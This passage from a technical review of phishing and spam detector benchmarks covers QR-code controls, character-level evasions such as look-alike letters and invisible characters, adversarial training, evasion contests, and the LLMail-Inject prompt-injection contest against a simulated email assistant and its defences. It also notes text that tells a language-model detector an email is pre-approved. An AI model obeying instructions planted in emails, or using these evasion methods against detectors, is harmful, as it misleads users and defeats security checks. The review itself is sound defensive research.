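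A benchmark should keep pages without logos and report recall on them separately, because including only pages with a clear logo would miss the simplest of these attacks. It should also give every detector the same reference list of brands. Otherwise a detector with a mediocre matching method and a long list may beat one with a better method and a short list.

The list matters even more for images inside emails. Park and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the 100 most common brands accounted for over 90% of phishing pages. In their own corpus, the top 100 covered only 43.8% of the emails that impersonated a company. McAfee was the third most impersonated company in the emails but is absent from the leading brands on phishing pages, perhaps because many McAfee scams ask the victim to phone. Such phone scams have no landing page, so a detector that examines only pages cannot catch them.

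### Controls for a fair test

A benchmark should offer each email in three versions: text-only (subject and body), image-only (pictures and rendered attachments), and joined (everything). If a detector scores the same on the text-only and joined versions, it gains nothing from the images. Publishing only the joined score would hide this.

A detector can get a higher joined score without reading the images. Phishing emails with PDFs tend to have very short bodies. If the legitimate emails in the dataset have long ones, a detector can learn that a short body with a PDF means phishing, without opening the file. A benchmark can prevent this by pairing the same cover note, such as "Please see attached", once with a genuine invoice and once with a fake one from the same supposed company. The two emails then differ only in the attachment, so a detector that ignores its contents must give both the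 same verdict.

Another useful control is to present the same message both as text and as an image of that text. Because the words are identical, a drop in recall must come from the change of format. Legitimate messages also need to be tested in both formats, since a detector may flag them just because they are images.

A test set for QR code phishing needs legitimate emails with QR codes, such as event tickets, parcel return labels, bills and instructions for setting up a login app. If only the phishing emails have codes, a detector that flags every code will get a perfect score. If a company receives 1,000 legitimate emails with QR codes and 5 phishing ones in a day, the same detector would catch all 5 attacks, but its precision on these emails would be about 0.5%.

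The legitimate QR codes should differ from the malicious ones only in where they lead. They should appear in the same mixture of PDFs, Word files and email bodies, with similar address lengths and error correction. Developers can create close pairs by taking a legitimate email and replacing its code with one for a phishing address of equal length. They should label these emails as constructed and score them separately, because an attacker would probably have written the surrounding text differently.

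Real QR codes can also contain secrets. A ticket code may admit whoever presents it, and the code for a login app contains the key that generates the user's passcodes. Blurring the code would protect the owner but make the email useless for the test. Developers can instead replace the code with a new one that contains invented details of the same type and length, and note the replacement in the record.

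## Altered and machine-written messages

An attacker can hide a request from a text classifier by putting it in a picture, or leave it as text and change the spelling, the characters or the entire wording. Researchers imitate these text changes by running known spam or phishing messages through software that alters them. This produces test messages with little effort, but the changes can stop the scam from working, and a detector that lets such a message through has not really made a mistake.

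### What makes an altered message valid

An altered message should enter a test set only if it meets four conditions:

- The link, phone number or reply address still works. A program can check this by comparing these items before and after the change.
- A reader still understands the message. The best check is to show people only the altered version and ask what it wants them to do.
- The alteration survives delivery. Mail programs, phone companies and messaging apps can strip or replace unusual characters, so testers have to send the message and examine what arrives.
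- The label is still true. A rewritten threat may turn into a polite reminder that asks for nothing, so someone who has not seen the original should label the new version.

Skipping these checks can distort the score considerably. Suppose a program alters 1,000 phishing messages and a detector misses 400 of them, for a recall of 60%. If 300 of the altered messages are invalid and the detector missed 200 of those, it caught 500 of the 700 valid ones, a recall of 71%. Invalid messages can also inflate recall, because badly garbled text is easy to flag.

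*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (Salman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) enforced some of these conditions in advance. For visible changes to spam texts, the software could alter only the 500 most frequent spam keywords, by one character each, and could not change links, email addresses or phone numbers. The printed formula is stricter, allowing only one changed word per message. The study also replaces whole words, which a one-character limit would rule out. Such limits make it likely that people can still read the message, but they don't measure readability.

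### Ways to alter a message

| Family | What the attacker does | Common problem in a test set |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling changes | adds, deletes, swaps or replaces letters, or splits a word with a space | the edits break the link or phone number |
| Word substitution | replaces words with others of similar meaning | the meaning drifts |
| Invisible characters | inserts characters that take up no space on screen | the messaging system strips them |
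| Look-alike letters | replaces letters with similar ones from another alphabet | a cleaning step changes or deletes them |
| Hidden text | adds words that the recipient cannot see | the dataset does not record what was visible |
| Full rewriting | keeps the scam and changes all the wording | the threat or request disappears |
| Text addressed to the detector | adds instructions for a language model | the text has no effect on other kinds of detector |

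The first four families exploit the difference between what people see and what software processes. A word-frequency classifier may have a large weight for "account" and none for "acc0unt". A Latin "a" and the Cyrillic letter that looks the same have different numeric codes, so a word containing the Cyrillic letter doesn't match the ordinary spelling in the classifier's vocabulary. An invisible character in the middle of a word can split it into two meaningless halves.

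Hidden text usually dilutes the evidence, as the words "Enron" and "Vince" would in a hidden footer. Text addressed to the detector is newer and works only on language models. It might state that a security team has already approved the email and that the correct label is "legitimate". A model that treats this as an instruction rather than as evidence may comply. A benchmark should include both kinds of text because many new detectors are prompted language models, but none of the tests described below covers either.

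### A test of apps, services and open models

Salman and colleagues ran one of the few attack tests on products that people use. They took their messages from the Super SMS Dataset, which has 67,010 texts from 2012 to 2024 and includes the UCI and SpamHunter collections. They counted any unsolicited message as spam, including scams. They set aside 5,000 legitimate and 5,000 spam messages for testing, then altered 300 of the spam messages in nine ways.

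The team tested three phone apps, three online spam-checking services and open models from Hugging Face. They downloaded 33 models but could run only 11, mostly because files were missing or incompatible. To test the apps, they sent the texts from a newly registered SIM card, so that sender reputation could not influence the result, and recorded by hand whether each app flagged the message.

Several systems did poorly even on ordinary spam. The best app, Mezo, missed 8% of it and wrongly flagged 4.1% of legitimate messages. The other two apps, SMS Shield and VeroSMS, missed about a quarter. Among the three services, none of which was built specifically for SMS, Spam Hunter caught 15% of the spam, OOPSpam caught 31%, and Plino caught 83% but also flagged 65% of legitimate messages. The researchers sorted 200 of the open models' misses by type and found that more than half were promotions,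 so the results partly measure detection of advertising, not only smishing.

To check whether the altered messages could be delivered, the team sent ten with each type of invisible alteration from a Samsung phone to another Samsung and to an iPhone, over both SMS and RCS, its internet-based successor. Invisible characters and look-alike letters arrived intact and displayed correctly. Text reordering, in which control characters make scrambled letters appear in the right order, failed because the sending app corrupted the control character. Earlier laboratory studies had treated reordering as a serious attack on text classifiers, but it apparently isn't one for SMS. The check used one SIM card in one country, so other phone companies may alter other characters.

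Look-alike letters also have a drawback for the sender. A standard SMS holds 160 characters, but a single Cyrillic letter forces the whole message into an encoding that allows only 70. A long spam text may therefore take up twice as many messages.

The next table gives the share of altered spam that selected detectors caught. The team trained the last four on the rest of the dataset.

| Detector | Unaltered | Added spaces | Word substitution | Invisible characters | Look-alike letters |
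|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mezo (app) | 89.6% | 47.3% | 72.5% | 42.6% | 41.2% |
| SMS Shield (app) | 78.5% | 51.4% | 68.6% | 45.2% | 42.7% |
| VeroSMS (app) | 79.3% | 54.8% | 72.2% | 46.3% | 40.4% |
| Open DistilBERT model | 97.7% | 65.8% | 79.8% | 91.3% | 31.9% |
| Open RoBERTa model | 99.7% | 58.7% | 76.0% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| Own BERT | 99.0% | 94.1% | 97.2% | 94.9% | 41.3% |
| Own fastText | 96.9% | 76.3% | 70.7% | 33.4% | 33.4% |
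| Own LSTM | 93.9% | 49.7% | 72.7% | 72.2% | 72.4% |
| Own support vector machine | 76.8% | 12.5% | 13.5% | 13.3% | 13.3% |

(RoBERTa is a relative of BERT, fastText classifies text using fragments of words, and an LSTM is an older kind of neural network that processes words in order.)

Look-alike letters more than halved the recall of both Mezo and the team's own BERT, which had performed well against every visible change. The altered messages would look normal to recipients. The paper's introduction describes all the tested systems as vulnerable, but the paper gives no attack results for the three online services.

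How a detector splits text into words explains much of the pattern. The support vector machine works from a list of whole words, so a one-character change removes a keyword from its input. This detector did about equally badly on every alteration. BERT splits an unfamiliar word into smaller pieces and can often recover some information from them. Its standard software also deletes many invisible characters before the model processes the text, which may be why BERT and the open DistilBERT model lost so little on the invisible-character test. RoBERTa's software keeps these characters, and the model's recall fell to 17.6% on that test.

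Alterations do not always help the attacker. One of the open models, a very small BERT, caught 78.3% of the unaltered messages but 89.0% of those with inserted letters. A benchmark should therefore publish results for each family of alterations as well as an average, which could hide both changes that improve detection and changes that severely reduce it.

### Training on altered messages

The usual remedy is adversarial training, in which developers add altered spam, correctly labelled, to the training data. Salman and colleagues altered a tenth of the spam in all nine ways and retrained BERT. Its recall on spam with look-alike letters rose from 41.3% to 99.5%. Its false positive rate stayed low but nearly tripled, from 0.30% to 0.82%.

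That detector had practised on every kind of change in the test. To find out what happens when an attacker tries something new, the researchers trained another copy of BERT on only two alterations, inserted letters and invisible characters, and held back the other seven. They then compared the two copies:

| Alteration held out of training | Recall before adversarial training | After training on two alterations | After training on all nine |
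|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Added spaces | 94.1% | 96.4% | 98.7% |
| Text reordering | 86.5% | 94.2% | 98.2% |
| Look-alike letters | 41.3% | 79.7% | 99.5% |

On the four other held-out changes, all visible, the two copies were within 0.3 percentage points of each other. The paper concludes that adversarial training transfers almost perfectly to similar alterations but much less well to different ones, such as look-alike letters, where the gap was 19.8 points.

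The second part of this conclusion is better supported than the first. BERT already caught between 94% and 97% of the messages with visible changes before any adversarial training, so there was little room for improvement or for a gap. Look-alike letters are the only deliverable held-out alteration that BERT handled badly at the start. Training on the other two alterations closed about two-thirds of the gap to full training but left a fifth of the spam undetected. A benchmark can repeat this test by keeping at least one family of alterations out of its public training data.

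It is also unclear what the retrained detectors learned. The fully trained BERT caught 97.9% of the unaltered spam and more than 98% of the spam in eight of its nine altered forms, so altering a message usually made it slightly easier to catch. Only spam had been altered in training, so the model may have learned to treat the alteration itself as evidence of spam. A Cyrillic letter in an English word may well be a good sign of spam, but a missing letter is not, since people often misspell words in legitimate texts. Invisible characters also have legitimate uses, for example in Hindi, Persian and some emoji. The 0.82% false positive rate comes from ordinary legitimate messages, so it cannot show whether the model flags these uses.

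The simplest control is to alter legitimate messages in the same ways and measure how many of them the detector flags. The test set should also include legitimate messages that already look altered, such as hurried texts full of typing errors and messages that mix English with Russian.

### The cost of combining detectors

Salman and colleagues propose a "minority rule", which combines several detectors and flags a message if any one of them flags it. An alteration that gets past one detector may not get past another that splits words differently, so the combination should catch more altered spam than a single detector. But it also raises every false alarm that any of its detectors raises.

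The table shows this trade-off for look-alike letters. The precision figures use the formula given earlier, with spam set at 5% of messages and each detector's recall measured on ordinary spam.

| Detector | Recall on look-alike letters | False positive rate | Precision at a 5% base rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BERT, no adversarial training | 41.3% | 0.30% | 95% |
| BERT trained on all nine alterations | 99.5% | 0.82% | 86% |
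| fastText, LSTM and the BERT trained on two alterations | 88.6% | 2.94% | 64% |
| All seven of the team's detectors | 85.0% | 11.36% | 32% |

The three-detector combination catches more than the BERT trained on two alterations, which caught 79.7% on its own. But if developers know about look-alike letters, training one BERT on them gives better recall than the combination, with far fewer false alarms. The reason to use the combination is therefore to protect against attacks that nobody has anticipated, and look-alike letters were the only deliverable attack in the study that seriously tested this protection.

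The 11.36% false positive rate reported for all seven detectors combined is probably wrong. Under the minority rule, every false alarm has to come from at least one member, so the combined rate cannot exceed the sum of the members' separate rates, which is only 6.4%. Even at 6.4%, precision would be about 45%, so adding detectors would still cause many false alarms. A similar combination of the seven open models had a false positive rate of 13.9%, which is consistent with its members' separate rates.

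For bank alerts and one-time passwords, where a blocked message can lock someone out of an account, the paper recommends requiring a majority or all of the detectors to agree. This reduces false alarms but gives up most of the protection. With the three-detector combination, recall on look-alike letters fell to 48.6% under majority voting and 20.6% when all three had to agree.

### Where the text and tables disagree

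The paper has several other inconsistencies. The two classes in the dataset add up to 67,018, not 67,010, a trivial difference. The three-detector combination's recall on look-alike letters is 91.42% in the text but 88.6% in the table. Many percentages also cannot come from a set of 300 altered messages. The reported 99.74%, for example, equals 391 of 392, and most of the two-decimal figures fit 392 as well. Mezo's 89.6% and 41.2% fit neither number, perhaps because some texts never arrived.

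The error rates for the apps and services are about half as high in the text as in the tables. For example, SMS Shield misses 27.39% of spam according to the table but 12.96% according to the text. For the three services, the two error rates in the text and the accuracy in the table add up to 100%, so the rates in the text are percentages of all messages. The tables have the correct rates, which are percentages of only the spam or only the legitimate messages.

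Two other problems matter more. According to the methods section, the messages for adversarial training came from the test set, but according to a later section, they came from the training set. If the first account is right, the detector trained on all nine alterations may have been trained on some of the messages it was tested on. The paper rules this out for the detector trained on two alterations. The paper also reports the apps' scores for text reordering, including 31.7% for Mezo, although the delivery check found that such messages could not be sent. The apps presumably received corrupted text.

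The unaltered versions of the 300 messages do not look like a random sample either. The open RoBERTa model caught 68% of the spam in the main test but 99.7% of these messages, while the team's support vector machine caught 90% in the main test and only 77% here. These differences are too large to be due to chance. The main finding still holds despite these problems, because a fall from 99% to 41% is much too large to come from a counting error. However, differences of a few points between detectors mean little.

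### Altered emails

Results on altered email are harder to interpret. Ahmed and Pourmoafi tested their two detectors on two datasets that Gholampour and Verma introduced at the IWSPA security workshop in 2023. The adversarial set has 275 emails (163 phishing and 112 legitimate), which four programs altered by changing characters or substituting words. The synthetic set has 5,000 computer-generated phishing emails and no legitimate ones.

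| | Word-frequency detector | DistilBERT |
|---|---:|---:|
| Phishing caught, ordinary test mail | 98.7% | 98.8% |
| Phishing caught, synthetic set | 85.0% | 89.0% |
| Phishing caught, adversarial set | 87.1% | 90.8% |
| Legitimate mail flagged, ordinary test mail | 1.6% | 0.7% |
| Legitimate mail flagged, adversarial set | 69.6% | 75.9% |

Most of the errors behind the fall in accuracy to about 64% were false alarms rather than missed phishing emails. The word-frequency detector missed 21 phishing emails and flagged 78 legitimate ones, while DistilBERT missed 15 and flagged 85. Labelling all 275 emails as phishing would have been 59% accurate.

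These false alarms do not measure evasion, because an attacker gains little from having other people's legitimate mail blocked. Either the programs' changes made legitimate emails look suspicious, or those emails already differed from the training mail. Both detectors caught about the same share of the altered phishing as of the synthetic phishing, which suggests that a change of source accounts for much of the drop in recall. There is no test of the same detectors on the original versions of the 275 emails, so the effect of the alterations cannot be separated from the effect of unfamiliar mail.

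The two detectors relied on different words, and each made about 25 mistakes that the other did not. Ahmed and Pourmoafi suggest combining the detectors. But both detectors were wrong on 75 of the 275 emails, so even a perfect rule for choosing between their verdicts would be right on only 200, or 73%.

Chiper and Ionescu found much smaller effects with detectors that process individual characters instead of words. They used DeepWordBug, one of the four programs used to create the IWSPA set, to swap, replace, delete or insert up to 10% of the characters in phishing emails. Their best detector, a small neural network called CharGRU, fell from 97.7% accuracy on normal mail to 96.0% on altered mail. They then changed 20% of the characters in 40% of the phishing emails in the training data and retrained the detector, which raised its accuracy on altered mail to 98.6%.

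As in the SMS study, only malicious messages had been altered, so the retrained detector may partly be detecting misspellings. The paper also doesn't mention any rule against altering links. If the edits changed a random 10% of the characters, a 39-character address would stay intact less than 2% of the time (0.9³⁹ ≈ 0.016). Many of the altered emails may have been harmless because their links no longer worked.

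The experiment also leaves out look-alike letters, the attack that did the most damage to BERT. The detectors recognise 95 characters (English letters, digits and common symbols), which do not include Cyrillic letters. Their resistance to misspelling is therefore little evidence of how they would handle that attack. The reported numbers for a third network, CharCNN, conflict, because its accuracy on unaltered mail is 93.7% and its weighted recall is 75.8%, though the two are the same quantity by definition.

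Chiper and Ionescu also compared CharGRU with Llama 3.2, a small language model that Meta released in September 2024, on 1,000 altered emails. CharGRU was 94.9% accurate and Llama 76.8%. But CharGRU had trained on thousands of similar emails, while Llama had at most a few examples in its prompt, and they call the test "zero-shot" in one place, which would mean it had none. The comparison shows that a small specialised detector can beat a small general one on familiar mail, but it doesn't show how the large models of 2026 would perform.

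### Emails written by language models

Altering a few characters leaves most of the original message in place, but a language model can rewrite the whole message or write a new one from a short description. Attackers use language models in both ways. Developers of test data increasingly do too, because it avoids publishing real people's mail.

Pajola and colleagues built E-PhishGen after finding that most papers relied on the same old corpora. It uses a language model to write new emails. Detectors that were nearly perfect on the old corpora did much worse on the new emails, which is good evidence that the old corpora are too easy. It is less clear why the new emails are harder, since they are machine-written and also differ from the old ones in subject matter and period.

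PEEK, the framework from Chen and colleagues, combines a language model with adversarial training in repeated rounds to produce better and more varied phishing emails. It also uses principles of persuasion to analyse how the tactics change. Because PEEK is designed to increase the supply of phishing emails, anyone who builds a test set from its output needs another source of legitimate mail. If humans wrote that mail, a detector can separate the two classes by whether a human or a machine wrote the message, just as it can use the word "Enron" as a shortcut.

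The IWSPA synthetic set has no legitimate mail, so the 100% precision that Ahmed and Pourmoafi report on it is guaranteed, as it is on the Nazario corpus.

The dataset that Tóth, Bisztray and Dubniczky (2025), in *Constructing and Benchmarking*, first described in November 2025 avoids this problem. Its current version, called PhishFuzzer, has 3,300 real emails and 19,800 rewritten ones, or six for each original. All three classes (phishing, spam and legitimate) have rewritten versions. The original project worked as follows:

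1. Volunteers gave the researchers emails from their work and personal accounts after removing private details. The researchers checked for anything that remained and added some mail from older public collections.
2. The researchers examined 20 emails by hand, and asked three language models, to decide what a rewrite must not change. They settled on links, file names, dates, numbers, identifiers and names.
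3. Several language models then rewrote the emails with instructions to keep those items, the intent and the emotional tone.
4. Each entry records whether a person or a model wrote the email, where it came from and in which year.

Fixing the links and numbers in advance protects the first validity condition, but it is harder to verify that a rewrite keeps the intent and tone. The researchers had two experts label the emotions in 100 emails, such as fear, greed or urgency, and asked four language models to do the same. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024, matched the experts' full set of emotions for only 25% of the emails. Its extra labels were often reasonable, so the disagreement is partly due to the vague task. But labels this unstable are not enough to confirm that a rewrite kept the original's appeal, so people would have to compare a sample of the originals with their rewrites.

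The current version gives results for two language models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro from early 2026 and Qwen 2.5 72B, an open model that Alibaba released in September 2024. Neither was trained on the dataset.

| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---:|---:|
| F1 for phishing, subject and body only | 0.939 | 0.893 |
| F1 for phishing, with links, sender domain and attachment details | 0.958 | 0.917 |
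| Confidence index across rewritten versions | 62.9% | 55.3% |

The confidence index presumably measures how often a model classifies every version of an email correctly. If so, both models misclassified at least one version of more than a third of the emails, which an ordinary F1 score would not show. Many of these errors probably involve spam, because both models had trouble telling it from legitimate mail. Adding the link and sender details reduced errors on phishing but caused both models to classify more spam as legitimate.

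Qwen was noticeably less accurate on emails from 2026, both real and synthetic, than on emails from public datasets. Machine-written style cannot fully explain the drop, since it also occurred on real emails. Tóth and colleagues suspect that the public emails were in Qwen's training data. Gemini remained accurate on the 2026 emails.

Rewriting also seems to affect deployed filters. Tóth and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Gmail's spam filter, SpamAssassin, the commercial filter Proofpoint and several trained classifiers were all substantially less accurate on phishing emails rephrased by a language model.

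### Machine-written legitimate mail as a control

A detector can recognise machine-written text without recognising fraud. Ahmed and Pourmoafi cite research in which AI-generated phishing emails were longer and more grammatically regular than older human-written ones, and a detector could learn these differences. But many people now use language models to draft ordinary business email, and a detector that relies on style would flag their messages too.

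Testing for this requires four groups of emails. These invented figures show the share that a detector might flag in each:

| | Written by people | Written by a language model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Phishing | 80% | 95% |
| Legitimate | 1% | 20% |

This detector would have a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1% on a test set that combines machine-written phishing with human-written legitimate mail. In a company where language models draft half of the legitimate mail, its false positive rate would be 10.5%. The detector flags machine-written mail more often than human-written mail in both classes, which suggests that it is reacting to style. We would have no reason to suspect this if it flagged 95% of the machine-written phishing but still only 1% of the machine-written legitimate mail.

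A benchmark that includes machine-written phishing should therefore include machine-written legitimate mail too. Ideally, the same models should rewrite both classes with the same instructions. If one model writes the phishing and another writes the legitimate mail, a detector can learn to tell the two models apart. The fourth validity condition also applies to legitimate mail, because a model may make a routine reminder so urgent that a careful reader would consider it phishing.

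Every entry also needs a record of whether a person or a language model wrote it. The instructions for *A Balanced Dataset for Spam and Smishing Detection using Large Language Models* let contributors either generate messages with a language model or collect real ones for all three classes, but the data file has columns only for the label and the text. Users therefore cannot separate generated messages from collected ones, or tell whether a high score comes from recognising fraud or machine-written text. For generated messages, the record should include the model's name and release date, because a detector may learn patterns in one model's writing and miss phishing written by its successor.

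Developers must also put all versions of an email in the same set when they split the data. With six rewrites per original and a random 80/20 split, the chance that a test email has no other version in the training set is 0.2⁶, or about 1 in 16,000. Nearly every test email would then share its links, names and numbers with a training email.

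## Recording how attackers adapt to different defences

A fixed set of altered phishing messages records what one attacker did to get past the detectors of that time. Developers of later detectors can study it, train on similar alterations and score well. But attackers can study the new detectors too, so a high score gives little indication of how a detector will handle what they try next. To measure that, testers need to let attackers see how the detector responds and try again, and to record every attempt.

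### Spam filtering as a game

In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues modelled spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary. The adversary gains something for each spam message that gets through but loses something for every change it makes to a message. A player's best response is the move that gains that player the most, given what the other player is doing.

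The spammer's best response to a word-frequency filter is easy to work out. Suppose a message scores 2.5 points above the blocking threshold, and adding the words "grammar", "abstract" and "syllabus" would lower the score by 1.2, 0.8 and 0.7 points. Adding all three lowers it by 2.7 points, which is enough to get the message through. If each added word reduces the spammer's utility by 1 and delivery increases it by 20, the spammer adds the words. If delivery increases it by only 2, the spammer leaves the message alone.

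Dalvi and colleagues ran this game on the Ling-Spam corpus, which has 481 spam messages. They then built a second filter that assumes the spammer has made the best response to the first one. These are the numbers of spam messages that each filter missed when a false alarm counted ten times as much as a miss:

| What the spammer does | Ordinary filter | Adversary-aware filter |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 94 | not reported |
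| Adds words | 481 | 93 |
| Adds words, paying by the letter | 477 | 94 |
| Replaces words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The ordinary filter missed every spam message after the spammer added words, while the second filter did about as well as if nobody had tampered with the mail. But the second filter faced exactly the spammer it was designed for. It was given the spammer's costs, and the spammer assumed the ordinary filter was still in place.

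The second filter also raised fewer false alarms, because it was designed on the assumption that no sensible spammer would send obvious spam unaltered. It therefore treats a message that looks like obvious spam as probably legitimate, and would let through ordinary spam that the sender had not disguised. A test of adaptation should always include the unaltered messages, because a defence that works against one attacker can fail against another.

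When Dalvi and colleagues let the filter and the spammer keep adapting to each other, the game did not reach a stable state. The filter learned to treat the added words as signs of spam, so the spammer stopped using them. The filter then stopped associating those words with spam, and they became useful to the spammer again. The filter's performance alternated between two values. Dalvi and colleagues point out that ordinary methods for handling drift do not solve this problem, because those methods allow the data to change over time but not in response to the filter.

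Real spammers do not know a filter's word weights. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) called it unrealistic to assume that they do, and studied an attacker who has to learn about the filter first. A benchmark should record how many test messages such an attacker needs, because sending them is part of the effort of an attack.

Researchers who study adversarial attacks more generally reached a similar view. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) defines an adaptive adversary as one who adapts to the specific details of a defence, and calls tests without one "of very limited utility". Existing attacks were tuned to existing defences, so they may fail against a new defence simply because nobody has adjusted them to it.

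### What an adaptation log contains

An adaptation log needs at least these fields:

| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| Starting message | The original, unaltered phishing message |
| Parent variant | The version that the attacker edited to make this one |
| Defence and version | The detector's name, version and blocking threshold |
| Feedback | Whether the attacker saw nothing, the label or the score |
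| Queries | How many times the attacker had tested this message so far |
| Time | When the attacker submitted the variant |
| Result | Whether the detector caught it, and its score |
| Validity | Whether the link still works and a reader still understands the request |

An anonymous identifier for the attacker is also useful, because it lets users separate one person's habits from a general weakness in the detector.

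Here is an invented log for one message. The detector blocks anything that scores 0.5 or more, and the attacker sees the score.

| Variant | Parent | Query | Score | Result | Valid? |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| 17-0 | none | 1 | 0.97 | caught | yes |
| 17-1 | 17-0 | 2 | 0.81 | caught | yes |
| 17-2 | 17-1 | 3 | 0.22 | missed | no, broken link |
| 17-3 | 17-1 | 4 | 0.64 | caught | yes |
| 17-4 | 17-3 | 5 | 0.41 | missed | yes |

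Without the validity check, the attacker would appear to have succeeded after three queries instead of five. The parent column shows that the attacker gave up on 17-2 and went back to 17-1. The attacker could see from the falling scores that the changes were working. An attacker shown only the labels would have seen "caught" for 17-0, 17-1 and 17-3, with no sign of progress, and might have stopped. Results from attackers with different feedback are therefore not comparable.

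The variants that got through make the hardest test set, but the failed ones are also worth publishing because they show how much work an attack took. A detector that lets through one variant in 5 is much weaker than one that lets through one in 5,000, yet a file of only the successes would not show the difference.

### Reading a cross-defence table

Logs for several detectors allow a more informative test. In this invented example, three teams start with the same 100 phishing messages, and each team works against one detector: A, B or C. Every team sees only labels and has 200 queries per message. At the end, it hands in its best valid variant of each message, even if the detector still catches it. The testers then run all the variants through all three detectors and count the misses:

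| Variants developed against | Missed by A | Missed by B | Missed by C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing (original messages) | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Detector A | 62 | 35 | 12 |
| Detector B | 41 | 58 | 14 |
| Detector C | 9 | 11 | 30 |

The diagonal cells (62, 58 and 30) show direct adaptation, in which the attacker could test messages on the detector being evaluated. The other cells in the last three rows show transfer, in which an attack developed against one detector also gets past another. Transfer matters most when the attacker cannot query the real target and has to practise on a substitute.

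If a benchmark published only the variants developed against A, detector A would have a recall of 38%, B 65% and C 88%, so B would look much better than A. But when attackers work on each detector directly, A catches 38 of the 100 messages and B catches 42, a difference that could easily be chance. C is still the best, but its recall drops to 70%. A fixed set puts the detector it was developed against at a disadvantage because it overstates the recall of all the others.

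A and B seem to share a weakness, since variants developed against either one often get past the other. For example, the two defences may split words in the same way. Adding C to A should therefore help more than adding B. However, an attacker could then develop variants against the combination, so it needs its own row and column as a fourth defence.

The table is useless if the teams submit only the variants that got through, because every number on the diagonal is then 100 by definition. It is also useless if one team has more queries or better feedback than the others, because the detector it attacks will look weaker than it is. The table should include a row for legitimate messages, because a detector that flags everything would otherwise appear perfect.

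### The phishing contests of 2021 and 2022

The Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition (MLSEC) produced some of the best public data on how people adapt to phishing detectors. CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021) describes the competition's first phishing contest, for which the company supplied the detectors. Nine participants received ten artificial phishing pages and edited the HTML to get past seven detectors. An edited page earned a point for each detector that gave it a phishing probability below 0.1, provided it still looked the same in a browser. The maximum score was 70.

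Four participants reached it. The winners, a team from the security company Kaspersky, used 320 queries, at least 70 of which were needed to submit the solution. CUJO AI's own testers had needed about 5,000, although they knew something about how the detectors worked. The participant in last place sent 110,222 queries, about 90% of the contest's total, and scored 3 points. An average number of queries per success would be almost meaningless here, because most of the queries came from this one unsuccessful participant.

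The published solutions all hid the phishing page in encoded form among harmless content and used a script to rebuild it in the browser. The third-placed participant went through a list of popular websites until he found a homepage that passed all seven detectors, then used it as the harmless content for every page. One trick could beat all seven because they used the same features, and each successive detector limited the values of a few more of them. A cross-defence table for this contest would show a great deal of transfer, but not whether the trick also works on a detector that examines screenshots or links.

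*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) analysed the contest and released about 500 megabytes of its submissions, so other researchers can run them on newer detectors.

CUJO AI changed the defence for the 2022 contest in response to the attacks. According to the company's report, *MLSEC 2022* (2022), some of the new detectors examined the page's structure after a browser had interpreted it, when the hidden content would be visible again. The report states that the earlier attacks no longer worked.

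Gao, Ampel and Samtani (2024) describe their entry in the contest in *Evading Anti-Phishing Models*. They first applied the 2021 winners' method to the ten new pages. It got past two of the eight detectors on every page, for 20 points out of 80. Two other detectors gave scores of about 0.2, not far above the limit. The remaining four, presumably the ones trained on the interpreted page, gave scores between 0.43 and 0.99. So the old method still worked on the detectors that had not changed much.

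Gao and colleagues then stopped using the script and placed the phishing content on top of a harmless page, covering it completely. This beat four detectors on all ten pages. They tried nine other websites as the harmless layer and found one that beat all eight detectors on the first page. When they used it on every page, 67 of the 80 scores fell below 0.1. But some of the pages no longer looked the same as the originals, so the attack earned 46 points, enough for third place. (The printed table implies 68 scores below 0.1 and 42 points. Points from an earlier attempt may explain part of the difference.) Without the check on appearance, the attack's success would have been overstated by almost half.

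The 2022 contest had no limit on queries and did not count them in the ranking. CUJO AI reports 78,214 requests in the phishing track, but does not break them down by participant. We can therefore see that attackers overcame the new defence, but not how much more work this took than overcoming the old one.

### A log of 461,640 attempts

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger contest on a different kind of attack, prompt injection, which means putting instructions for a language model in text that it processes. Participants wrote emails that tried to make a simulated email assistant, based on a language model, send a message its user had not asked for. The emails are not phishing because they targeted a machine rather than a human reader, so the results do not measure phishing detectors. But the log of their attempts is a good model for a phishing benchmark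 because people attacked several defences under the same rules.

The first phase ran from December 2024 to February 2025, with 621 participants in 292 teams and 370,724 submissions. The second ran in March and April 2025 and added 218 participants and 90,916 submissions. Removing repeats left 208,095 emails. Participants knew in general how each defence worked but not its exact settings, and failed attempts carried no penalty. The assistant used one of two language models from 2024, Microsoft's Phi-3-medium or OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini.

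Each record contains the email, the team's anonymous number, the time and the level, which identifies the model and the defence. It also contains five yes-or-no results: whether the assistant retrieved the email, whether the defence missed it, whether the assistant tried to send a message, whether the recipient was right, and whether the content was right. Participants saw the same five results. The main missing field is the parent variant, which users can partly reconstruct by sorting each team's submissions by time.

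The contest tested four defences separately and in combination:

| Defence | How it works | Teams that succeeded | Mean attempts before first success |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Text classifier | looks for signs of an attack in the wording | 60.0% | 89 |
| Spotlighting | marks the email's text and tells the model not to obey it | 52.9% | not reported |
| TaskTracker | checks whether the email has shifted the model's internal state towards a new task | 44.0% | 159 |
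| LLM judge | asks a language model whether the email is an attack | 31.8% | 506 |
| All combined | applies every defence at once | 16.6% | not reported |

The success rates are for GPT-4o-mini on one of the first phase's four levels, where the attack also had to make the assistant send a figure from another email. The numbers of attempts are averages over all four levels. The three detectors rank in the same order on both measures. The attempt averages leave out teams that never succeeded, however many times they tried, so beating the LLM judge probably took more than 506 attempts on average. A few very persistent teams also had a strong influence on the averages, as the standard deviations are even larger (948 for the judge).

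Fewer than 1% of the first-phase submissions achieved every goal. About 4% of the submissions that the defences missed made the assistant try to send a message, compared with about 19% of those they caught. Part of this gap must come from harmless emails that participants sent to observe the defences. But the gap also suggests that attackers often had to weaken an attack to hide it, which is another reason to check that every phishing variant still works.

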